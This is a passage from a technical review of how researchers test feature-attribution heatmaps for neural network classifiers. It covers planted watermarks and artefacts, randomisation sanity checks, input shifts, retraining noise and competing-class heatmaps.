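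This neural network is a counterexample to the strongest form of the salience claim, that a mark's salience is enough to produce a high score in any model. Lapuschkin and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and trained it further on the PASCAL images. Its heatmap for the same horse photograph highlighted the horse and rider, not the watermark, and removing the watermark left both the heatmap and the prediction virtually unchanged. The comparison is informal, because the two classifiers needed different LRP rules and the edited photographs are individual examples, but for both classifiers the heatmap agrees with the effect of editing the photographs.

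Removing the watermark is what made the original finding convincing, but two later papers rely more on the heatmap. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained VGG16, a standard image network, on the PASCAL photographs. It computed many LRP heatmaps of one horse picture from randomly varied versions of the network, and the watermark had high relevance in at least 95% of them. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same for two horse photographs. Both papers present this as confirmation that the network relied on the watermark. High relevance is too weak a basis for that conclusion, because in the cat and dog experiment the watermark had even higher relevance for networks that had never seen one.

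The cat and dog experiment also used only one small type of network, trained from scratch on a few thousand photographs. A network with broader training, like the one that ignored the horse watermark, may react less to unfamiliar logos. Clark and colleagues agree that other designs could give a more nuanced picture.

The experiment did not test rare features. Half of all training photographs had the watermark in both the informative and the uninformative condition, and none had it in the remaining condition, so the experiment compared a very common feature with a novel one. A watermark on 1 training photograph in 100 might score like the common one if those few examples were enough to train the network to disregard it, or like the novel one if they were not.

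## Other experiments with features planted in the data

Researchers don't know in advance which pixels a classifier uses in an ordinary photograph, so they can't check whether its heatmap is correct. Planting a mark that predicts the label, as in the cat and dog experiment, partly solves this problem, because a correct heatmap should then highlight the mark.

However, a classifier can often do well without the planted mark. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a classifier trained on images of dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched the labels. It treats the background as what attribution methods should highlight, and they did highlight it. But in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate on the background alone, the animal alone and both together.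 A heatmap that highlighted the animal could therefore have been just as correct.

### Labels that only the planted feature can predict

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by making the original images useless for predicting the labels. They keep each image's label with probability r, flip it otherwise, and then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. If r is at least 0.5, a classifier that uses only the original image has an expected accuracy of at most r. With r = 0.5, a network that gets 95% of 200 test images right must be using the artefact, since the probability of guessing that well is below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

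Researchers collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species and trained 100 networks, each on photographs of two similar species with one of five artefacts: a watermark, blur, added noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy networks had an accuracy above 95%. For these, nearly all of the total absolute attribution score should fall in the region that the artefact can alter.

None of the five methods tested achieved this consistently. The methods were the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of the score in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random heatmap.

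In a further test, they varied how visible the artefact was, for instance by changing the watermark's font size, while keeping the labels entirely dependent on it. SHAP gave more visible watermarks higher scores. The other combinations of method and artefact showed no consistent trend, which is evidence against visibility being a universal cause of high scores.

The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, although its absence was the only evidence for a negative label. Zhou and colleagues therefore also count scores in the empty region as correct. They criticise earlier studies for considering only the mark added to the class in question, because this can penalise a method for a correct attribution.

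Their standard is also a little too strict. High accuracy shows which feature determines the class, but other pixels can still change the logit. Suppose the logit is 10m + o, where the artefact m and the bird o are each +1 or −1. The sign of m always determines the class, but changing o still shifts the logit by 2, so giving the bird 1/11 of the attribution would be faithful. This could explain a small shortfall from 100%, but probably not one of 31 points.

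When r is above 0.5, the birds become useful for classification again. Zhou and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to the classifier's accuracy and show that at least a fraction 1.5 − r of a perfect classifier's performance comes from the artefact, which is 60% at r = 0.9. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but its scores for the other artefacts did not.

They ran a similar test on beer reviews, assigning labels at random and then changing every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, so it must have relied on the articles. This test examined attention weights, which the network uses to weight words and which many people read as attribution scores. Articles, a very common feature, determined the output but received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9%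 share of the words. Networks that must select a few words before classifying did much better, nearly always selecting the articles.

### Several objects in one scene

A real classifier may combine several parts of an image. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, simulated this with small black images containing up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They labeled the images by seven rules. Under a simple rule, an image is positive if it contains the large box. Under a complex one, the label depends on the small box when the large box is present, and on the letter when it is absent. To confirm that each network had learned its rule, they tested it on new images with every possible combination of objects.

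A method counted as successful if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects. With simple rules, most of the ten methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Even the better methods assigned part of the score to an irrelevant object when one was present. With complex rules, one variant of LRP was the only method that succeeded for every combination of objects, and it did so on only one of the five rules. Integrated gradients highlighted almost every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from the heatmaps.

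The black background may have made the better methods look more accurate than they are. If black is encoded as 0, methods that multiply by the pixel's value automatically give the background a score of 0, so the entire total goes to the objects. The four methods that failed don't multiply by the pixel's value. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below one half, even for simple rules.

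### A digit that changes places

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli built a dataset called BlockMNIST to test the plain gradient in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square with diagonal lines, placed one above the other in random order. Their networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of the predictions. Yet the gradient heatmaps highlighted both the square and the digit. The square appears in every training image, so a feature can receive a seemingly undeserved high score without being rare or novel.

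The digit's changing position appears to cause the problem. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the heatmaps highlighted only the digit. They call the problem "feature leakage" because the heatmap of one image also marks places where informative features occur in other images.

A two-input model shows how this happens. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where one input is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other is 0. At (1, 0), the gradient is 1 for both inputs, although only x₁ contains evidence of the class. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. On a simplified version of the data, a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes can have a gradient that is equally large wherever the signal can occur and zero elsewhere.

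The gradient still measures sensitivity accurately, but it doesn't show what the model relied on in this image. Gradient times input gives 1 and 0, which correctly shows what the model relied on here. The example also suggests that an unfamiliar mark can get a high score if it appears where informative features often occur, because the network is already sensitive to changes there.

Adversarial training, in which each training step uses images slightly altered to mislead the network, largely removed the problem. The resulting networks were just as accurate on BlockMNIST, but their gradients highlighted only the digit.

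To find out whether the same is true of real photographs, where nobody knows the right answer, Shah and colleagues devised a measure called DiffROAR:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% of pixels − accuracy with the bottom k% of pixels

Pixels are ranked by the size of the gradient. Each accuracy comes from a new network, trained and tested on images with all the other pixels blanked out. Retraining addresses an objection that *AttributionLab* (2023) raises against removal tests, namely that the output may change because the altered image is unlike the training data. A random ranking gives a DiffROAR of 0 on average.

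| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Positive | Positive, and clearly higher |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | About the same as a random ranking for most k | Positive |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet photographs in 10 groups | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

For ordinary networks on the two photograph datasets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were better evidence for the label than those with the largest. This fits Srinivas and Fleuret's finding that penalizing large gradients improves heatmaps. But DiffROAR measures how useful the pixels are to a new network. The original network may have used different pixels, so a negative score does not prove that its gradients were unfaithful.

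### Regions that cannot affect the output

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele cut connections in trained networks instead of trying to control what the networks learned. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gave each photograph its own output, which the other three could not influence. Any score those three received for that output was therefore certainly wrong.

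The plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients were almost perfect on this test, called DiFull. That was almost guaranteed, because the slope for a disconnected pixel is exactly 0. The result still limits the salience explanation, since these methods would give no score to a watermark in a disconnected region, however bright or unfamiliar it was.

Grad-CAM did fail when Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners of the grid. It highlighted both, although only one was connected to the output. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each internal map one weight for all positions. If a map responds to dogs and the connected dog raises the output, the weight is positive, and the map highlights every dog in the grid.

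Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot show whether the scores within the connected photograph are correct. When they left the connections in place, the pixel-level heatmaps of gradient-based methods were so noisy that positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Averaging the signed scores of integrated gradients over wide neighbourhoods improved this considerably, which would be expected if much of the noise consists of positive and negative scores that cancel. The same averaging helped gradient times input in one network but not in two others that rescale their internal values.

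### Hidden faults

Heatmaps can help developers find unknown faults only if they don't also signal a fault when there is none. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using artefacts such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands. They called a model faulty if adding the tag switched more than 85% of other images to the class linked with it. In a normal model, the figure was below 10%.

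They then compared each heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. On their similarity scale, identical images score 1 and two random images score far below 0.1. In each cell, the first number is for faulty models and the second is for normal ones.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
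| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

A useful method would score high for marking the tag in models that rely on it and low in normal models, but the two scores are often close. For dog breeds, the plain gradient marked the tag slightly more clearly in the normal models. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best when the model relied on it, but it also usually raised the most false alarms.

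The normal models had presumably never seen the tag in training, so these false alarms may be another case of a novel feature getting high scores. They may not be errors in the methods, because a tag can shift the logits without changing the predicted class. The similarity scale also compares whole pictures rather than the tag's score alone.

None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on a blurred background. In a study with 200 participants, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps of a faulty model gave it a median rating of 3 on a scale from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). A warning about possible artefacts did not change the median. When people saw no explanation, the median was 4.

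In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet to account for differences between heatmaps caused by random starting weights. They flagged a suspect network only if its heatmaps were further from the normal ones than any normal network's heatmaps were from the rest. All the attribution methods detected severe faults, such as training on very noisy images. None detected the three networks that were each trained without one of the 1,000 classes, or the one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

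They also trained four networks on photographs with the class number printed in the corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the images. Integrated gradients flagged all four networks, guided backpropagation flagged two, and Grad-CAM flagged one. A second test measured how well unusual heatmaps identified the images on which a network behaved abnormally, where guessing would score 50%.

| Share of training images with the number | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
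|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82% | 77% | 85% | 42% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72% | 77% | 80% | 69% |
| Grad-CAM | 53% | 55% | 53% | 53% |

These results show no consistent effect of how common the printed number was. However, they measure the number's score only indirectly, by comparing each heatmap with those of normal networks, for which the number was a new feature. A method that gave a mark the same high score whether it was learned or new would therefore do poorly on this test.

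In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues planted much rarer features. They pasted small pictures, such as a smiley or a strawberry, into 1 in every 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. This was enough for the pictures to control the network's output. With the smiley added, for instance, the network classified 95.8% of test images as a bullfrog. An attribution method would therefore be correct to give the smiley a high score.

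Yet most of the 16 attribution tools they tried struggled to outline the picture better than a simple edge detector. A network may need only part of a smiley to recognise it, and a heatmap that marks only the mouth would match the full outline poorly, so this result does not show that the scores were too low. Denain and Steinhardt interpret it as showing that most methods located the picture approximately. In either case, these methods did not exaggerate this rare feature in any obvious way.

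### How few examples a model needs

Casper and colleagues planted a fault deliberately, but a model can also come to rely on a rare feature by accident. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) report in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* that a face classifier whose training data included one picture of Tony Blair with a pink background became more likely to label other pictures with pink backgrounds as Tony Blair.

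To find out how many examples this takes, they added a fixed pattern to between 0 and 5,000 training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points. With a strong pattern of random noise, three training examples were enough to increase this count significantly in all six combinations of dataset and class that they highlight, and in some cases one was enough. Small, localised patterns generally had less effect than noise spread over the whole image.

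Natural features can have the same effect. In one set of trials, Yang and colleagues removed every training photograph with a certain setting, such as autumn, and then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of the nine trials, putting back ten photographs (less than 0.02% of the training data) significantly increased how often the network mistook other objects in that setting for that kind of object.

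These experiments show that neural networks can rely on rare features, so a high score for a rare feature may correctly indicate that the network relies on it. Novel features also affect networks. Those that had never seen a pattern became less accurate when it appeared at test time, especially if it was strong.

A short calculation shows why so few examples can suffice. Suppose a linear model predicts a number and training minimises the squared error. A yes/no marker occurs in a share p of the examples, and the other features, whose weights we hold fixed, leave an error e on those examples. With a penalty of λw² on the marker's weight w, training minimises

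p(e − w)² + λw², which gives w = e · p / (p + λ)

Without a penalty, w equals e however rare the marker is, so w jumps to its full size with the first marked example. Yang and colleagues found such a jump in their analysis of linear regression, provided the marker stands out clearly from the noise. With a penalty of λ = 0.0001 and 60,000 examples, w is 14% of e for one marked example, 63% for ten and 94% for a hundred. Adding random noise of variance λ to the marker's input has the same effect as the penalty. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, weight decay and added noise both reduced the networks' reliance on rare patterns, but neither eliminated it.

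In this model, rarity alone never increases the weight. As in the earlier linear classifier, a rare marker gets a large weight if the other features predict the marked examples badly. With a reference of zero, the marker's score equals its weight, w, and is faithful to the model.

None of the experiments described here tests the formula's prediction about scores. Yang and colleagues varied the number of training examples but did not measure attribution scores. Their closest result is a map of the largest weight leaving each pixel in a simple network, in which the weights in the patterned corner grow as the number of examples rises from 0 to 10, 100 and 2,000. Denain and Steinhardt varied the share of marked images only between 10% and 100%. One could settle the question by repeating the cat and dog experiment with the watermark on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 training photographs, and recording both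 the watermark's score and its effect on the logit.

### How the coding of a rare category changes its score

In tables of patient data, a rare category's attribution score also depends on how developers turn the category into numbers. They usually divide each column by its standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes/no column where p is the fraction of records marked yes. A marker that occurs once in 60,000 records then has an extreme value, about 245, when present.

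This weakens the protection that weight decay gives against rare features. Because the input is so large, a tiny weight has a large effect, and the penalty on a tiny weight is negligible. If the developers also subtract the column's mean and leave the bias free of the penalty, the marker's effect in the calculation above becomes

e / (1 + λ(1 − p))

With λ = 0.0001, this is 99.99% of e even for a single marked example, compared with 14% before.

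The same scaling makes attribution methods disagree about how important rare features are. Suppose two markers each raise the logit by 1, and one occurs in 1% of records and the other in 50%. After scaling, the plain gradient is 0.1 for the rare marker and 0.5 for the common one, so the rare marker appears a fifth as important. In a record that contains both, gradient times input is 0.99 for the rare marker and 0.5 for the common one, so the rare marker appears about twice as important.

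Categorical features with more than two values create another problem. Suppose 60% of X-rays come from hospital A, 39% from B and 1% from C, and that coming from A, B or C adds 0, 1 or 2 to the logit, respectively. Developers usually give each hospital a yes/no column and often drop one of them, because the remaining columns already identify the hospital. The table shows the scores for an X-ray from C in two linear models with identical outputs.

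| Column dropped | Reference of zero | Reference of the training mean | Sum with the training mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B: 0, C: 2 | B: −0.39, C: 1.98 | 1.59 |
| C | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 1.20, B: 0.39 | 1.59 |

If the reference is zero, the rare hospital's score is 2 or nothing, depending on which column the developers dropped. If the reference is the training mean, the score can be assigned to the columns of the two hospitals that the X-ray did not come from. Adding up the scores for all the category's columns solves this, because the sum is 1.59 in both models.

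Such a sum doesn't help with a hospital that opened after training. That hospital has no column, so its X-rays have a 0 in every hospital column, and the model treats them as though they came from the hospital whose column the developers dropped.

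## Tests that change the model or the encoding of the input

The two hospital models give the same output for every X-ray, yet their attribution scores for an X-ray from hospital C can differ. If scores describe what a model computes, they should change when the computation changes and stay the same otherwise. Researchers test both expectations by comparing the heatmaps of two models. This doesn't require knowing the correct heatmap, so the tests work on ordinary photographs as well as on data with planted features.

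### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. After each step, they computed a new heatmap and compared it with the original. They randomised their largest network, an Inception v3 image classifier trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps.

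In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes |
| Grad-CAM | Heatmap changes | Heatmap changes |
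| Guided backpropagation | No change | Most of the digit still scores positive |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, shape of the digit stays |

The result for guided backpropagation was partly a mistake. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that a bug in the code had kept the method's heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random. But they confirmed that the heatmaps don't change when only the last layer is random, which is a serious failure because that layer determines which class the network chooses.

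For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result of the randomization test depends on whether the scores keep their signs. Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation between signed scores from before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When they used absolute scores, the heatmaps stayed similar through much more of the randomization.

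This effect can be large. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are 0, roughly as in a white digit on a black background. Multiplying the image by two unrelated lists of random slopes gives two heatmaps that are both 0 on those pixels, so the rank correlation of their absolute scores is at least 0.98. With signed scores, the correlation is about 0. A heatmap of absolute scores can therefore mostly reproduce the image, which fits the results of the cat and dog experiment. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who co-invented integrated gradients, showed that their method passes the test if the scores keep their signs.

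Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The two often looked very similar, especially for guided backpropagation. To explain this, they analysed a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel affects nine positions, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights for the positions where the ReLU is on. The gradient is therefore constant within a uniform area, where the ReLU is on at all nine positions or off at all nine, but changes at an edge, where it is on at only some of them.

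This happens even if the filter is random. A watermark with sharp edges can therefore stand out in a plain gradient heatmap when the network has learned nothing, although the formula does not contain the pixel's value. The gradient would still be correct, because this network does respond differently at edges.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have determined the outcome. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network responds to the digit, and a trained network should rely on it too. Even a perfect method would then produce similar heatmaps for both networks.

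Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. In another, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's heatmaps highlighted the espresso, while the random network's highlighted both pictures. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave this result, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

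Their evidence consists mainly of example heatmaps, and it addresses only part of the criticism. Training on a new task can change a network's early layers as well as its late ones. Guided backpropagation heatmaps can therefore change after the new training even if they don't depend on the last layer.

Binder and colleagues, several of whom developed LRP, accept that heatmaps should depend on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when the weights are randomised. In their experiments on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse in the randomisation test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions of each photograph, guided backpropagation and LRP were better at finding regions that mattered to the output.

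One cause of the discrepancy is that the test favors noisy attributions. It often measures similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would score near 0, which counts as an almost perfect result. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they have an advantage.

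The test also requires too much change in the scores. When only the top layers are randomized, the lower ones still work as trained. If their output doesn't depend on a feature, later layers can't recover it, so its score should be 0 before and after randomization. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Suppose two units with activations of 5 and 1 feed into a unit whose new weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on 0. The weaker unit makes the larger contribution, ignoring signs, only 13% of the time. Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for groups of units.

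Randomising a layer hardly changes some networks. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one of its late layers, the new logits correlated with the old ones. The LRP heatmap also stayed largely the same, as it should when the network's output changes little.

It is therefore only weak evidence against a method if an object remains visible in its heatmap after randomisation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents an LRP heatmap in which a bird is still recognisable after several blocks of weights are randomised, and a heatmap from a modified version of LRP in which much of the bird is gone. The modification is an improvement only if the partly random network has stopped responding to the bird, which the test does not measure. Binder and colleagues recommend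 using randomisation only to find out whether the weights affect a heatmap at all. Guided backpropagation fails even this weaker test if only the last layer is randomised.

### Why some heatmaps ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues explain why several methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rule fail in this way. The clearest case is the alpha-beta rule of LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions. At each layer, a matrix of non-negative shares determines how much relevance each unit sends to each unit below. The full backward pass multiplies these matrices together.

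Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in that lower layer. All the relevance starts at the first unit of the top layer when explaining class A, and at the second when explaining class B.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
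| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |
| 5 | 0.5002, 0.4998 | 0.4998, 0.5002 |

Each layer mixes the relevance further, and after five layers the two explanations are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices has this effect, apart from some special cases. The result has the same proportions whatever the later layers send back, and only its overall size or sign can change. Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the difference in size.

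Negative entries can prevent the mixing. For example, a matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates both lists of relevance by the same angle, so they stay at right angles to each other through any number of layers.

Sixt and colleagues tested which methods lose information in practice by backpropagating two random relevance vectors through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, and measuring how closely the vectors aligned as they passed through the layers.

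| Method | Loses information about later layers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | Yes | All shares are non-negative |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = −1 | Yes | Measured, although some shares are negative |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | Yes | They discard negative signals at every ReLU |
| Epsilon rule with negligible ε | No | It matches gradient times input |
| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative relevance influence each other |

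When they removed the interaction between positive and negative relevance from DeepLIFT, it lost information as well.

Because of this loss, the α = 1 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for one photograph. Across 200 images, the affected methods gave nearly the same heatmap for the true class and a randomly chosen one, with a structural similarity (SSIM) close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Sixt and colleagues suspect that few people noticed this because the usual test photographs contain only one kind of object.

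Using different rules for different layers, as LRP specialists advise, helps only partly. With the epsilon rule in the last layers of VGG-16 and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, the heatmaps changed when the weights were randomized. But the last layers could only make whole regions stronger or weaker, without changing the details inside them, and in ResNet-50 the problem remained.

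This may help explain why the alpha-beta rule gave the never-seen watermark such a high score in the cat and dog experiment. If a heatmap contains little information about the later layers, it depends mostly on how the early filters respond to edges and contrast. Clark and colleagues did not check whether this happened in their networks, which had only three convolutional layers. It did happen in the six-layer network of Sixt and colleagues for α = 1.

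### The same network with a different zero

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the opposite expectation, that scores should stay the same if the model's behaviour does. They added a constant m to the inputs and corrected the biases in the first layer. A unit that computed w·x + b now computes

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

so every later layer receives the same numbers as before. The two networks have the same weights and make the same predictions.

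A single unit with two input pixels illustrates what happens to the scores. Let f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1, where x₁ lies on a white pen stroke and x₂ on the black background. If black is 0 and white is 1, the input is (1, 0) and f = 3. Subtracting 1 from every pixel makes black −1 and white 0, so the input becomes (0, −1). The bias increases to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to compensate, and f is still 3.

| Method | Black = 0, white = 1 | Black = −1, white = 0 |
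|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | 2, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Integrated gradients from black | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

With gradient times input, the entire score moves from the stroke to the background, because the background pixels are now the ones far from zero. A white watermark would lose its score in the same way. How extreme a pixel's value is therefore depends on the choice of encoding, which has no effect on the predictions.

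Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy in either encoding. The inverted-colour experiment with the watermark had a similar result, but it involved training new networks. In the digit test the weights are identical for both encodings, so only the attribution method can account for the difference.

The shift can also vary from pixel to pixel, as long as it is the same for every image. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to all the images, it appeared in the heatmaps. They could even choose what a heatmap would show. To make gradient times input produce any desired picture s for one image, they solved for the shift:

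m = s / (∂f/∂x) − x

With shifts of at most 0.3 per pixel, the heatmap for a digit visibly contained a hand-drawn cat.

Integrated gradients failed these two tests even with a black reference because of the reference, not the formula. Kindermans and colleagues used a uniform image as "black", although the shift had added a checkerboard or a cat to every image, including black ones. If the reference receives the same shift as the inputs, x − x′ doesn't change and neither do the scores. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats any change under such a shift as unwanted sensitivity. This is too strict for integrated gradients, whose scores may change only because the reference no longer represents the same thing.

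The plain gradient passes the test because the test shifts the inputs without rescaling them. Rescaling a feature changes its gradient, as with the rare and common markers in the scaled patient records, but does not change gradient times input. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions after either shifting or rescaling if the developers re-encode the reference along with the data.

### Training the same network again

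Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts compute slightly different functions, so some difference between their heatmaps is legitimate. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how large it is. They trained 30 networks of each of three designs on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they calculated the average heatmap μ and the standard deviation σ of each pixel's score across the networks, and then

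signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. Below 1, the variation between networks is larger than what they have in common.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
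| Grad-CAM | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

The accuracy of the ResNet18 networks gave no hint of these differences, since it always lay between 87.4% and 89.1%.

The ratio depends partly on whether a method's scores can be negative. If 30 heatmaps with positive and negative scores had nothing in common, their average would still not be exactly zero, and the ratio would be about 0.18. Grad-CAM's scores are never negative, so they can't cancel out, and the ratio would be about 1.7 even if every map consisted of independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Grad-CAM's lead may therefore be partly an artefact, although Woerl and colleagues obtained a similar ranking with SSIM on four photographs.

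Random starting weights are only one source of the variation. When the ResNet18 networks started from the same weights and differed only in the random choices made during training, the ratio for the plain gradient rose from 0.69 to just 0.83. In tests on small pictures of clothing, gradients varied more in deeper networks, less in wider ones, and least in the simplest linear models.

Averaging the heatmaps of n networks reduces their random variation by a factor of √n, or about 5.5 for 30 networks. It does not remove what the networks have in common, including the effects of shortcuts in the training data and of weaknesses in the network design and the attribution method.

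Averaging scores across classifiers can remove a novel feature's score. Across many linear classifiers that have never seen the hospital's new marker, the positive and negative leftover weights cancel, and the marker's average score approaches 0. That result suits a researcher studying the disease, but it would mislead a hospital whose own classifier reacts to the marker. Absolute scores, which Clark and colleagues used for the watermark, do not cancel when averaged.

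### Heatmaps for competing classes

When a network gives similar probabilities to "tiger shark" and "great white shark", a user may want to know which features led it to choose one over the other. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether heatmaps can show this. For each photograph, they computed one heatmap for the most probable class and one for the runner-up, selected the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each, and measured how much the two selections overlapped. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. They tested Grad-CAM and four close relatives on four networks trained on ImageNet.

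The method failed in 10 of the 20 combinations. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201, and it failed there too when Williamson and colleagues computed the heatmaps from a different late layer. They describe many of the heatmaps as nearly identical, but an overlap of half is too small to support that claim. However, the pass mark is lenient, because two random selections of 5% would overlap by only about 5%.

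A faithful method can fail this test. If one feature adds the same large amount to both logits, it rightly dominates both heatmaps, even though it does not affect the choice between the classes. Scores for the difference between the logits would omit it, as they did the common term that Srinivas and Fleuret described. Grad-CAM heatmaps may overlap for this reason, whereas the alpha-beta rule gives similar heatmaps because it loses information.

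Williamson and colleagues propose a method, also called CASE, that takes a class's gradient and removes the part shared with the three classes the network most often confuses with that class. CASE passed on all four networks, which is expected, since it was designed to make heatmaps differ. Masking the pixels CASE selected did not lower the networks' confidence significantly more than masking those selected by Grad-CAM.

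### Wrong scores that would pass

Passing these tests shows that a method's scores depend on the model in some way, but not that they are correct. For example, flipping plain gradient heatmaps from left to right gives each pixel the score of a pixel on the other side of the image. The flipped heatmaps still change when the weights change, stay the same when the inputs shift, and differ between classes and across training runs exactly as much as the originals do.

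The tests would also miss a method that exaggerates the importance of rare features. If a method multiplied the gradient by 100 for every feature that occurs in fewer than 1% of training examples, its scores would still change when the weights were randomized and stay the same when the input was shifted by a constant. Researchers have to change the feature itself and compare its score with the effect on the output to detect such an error.

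## Tests that remove features, and the unusual inputs they create

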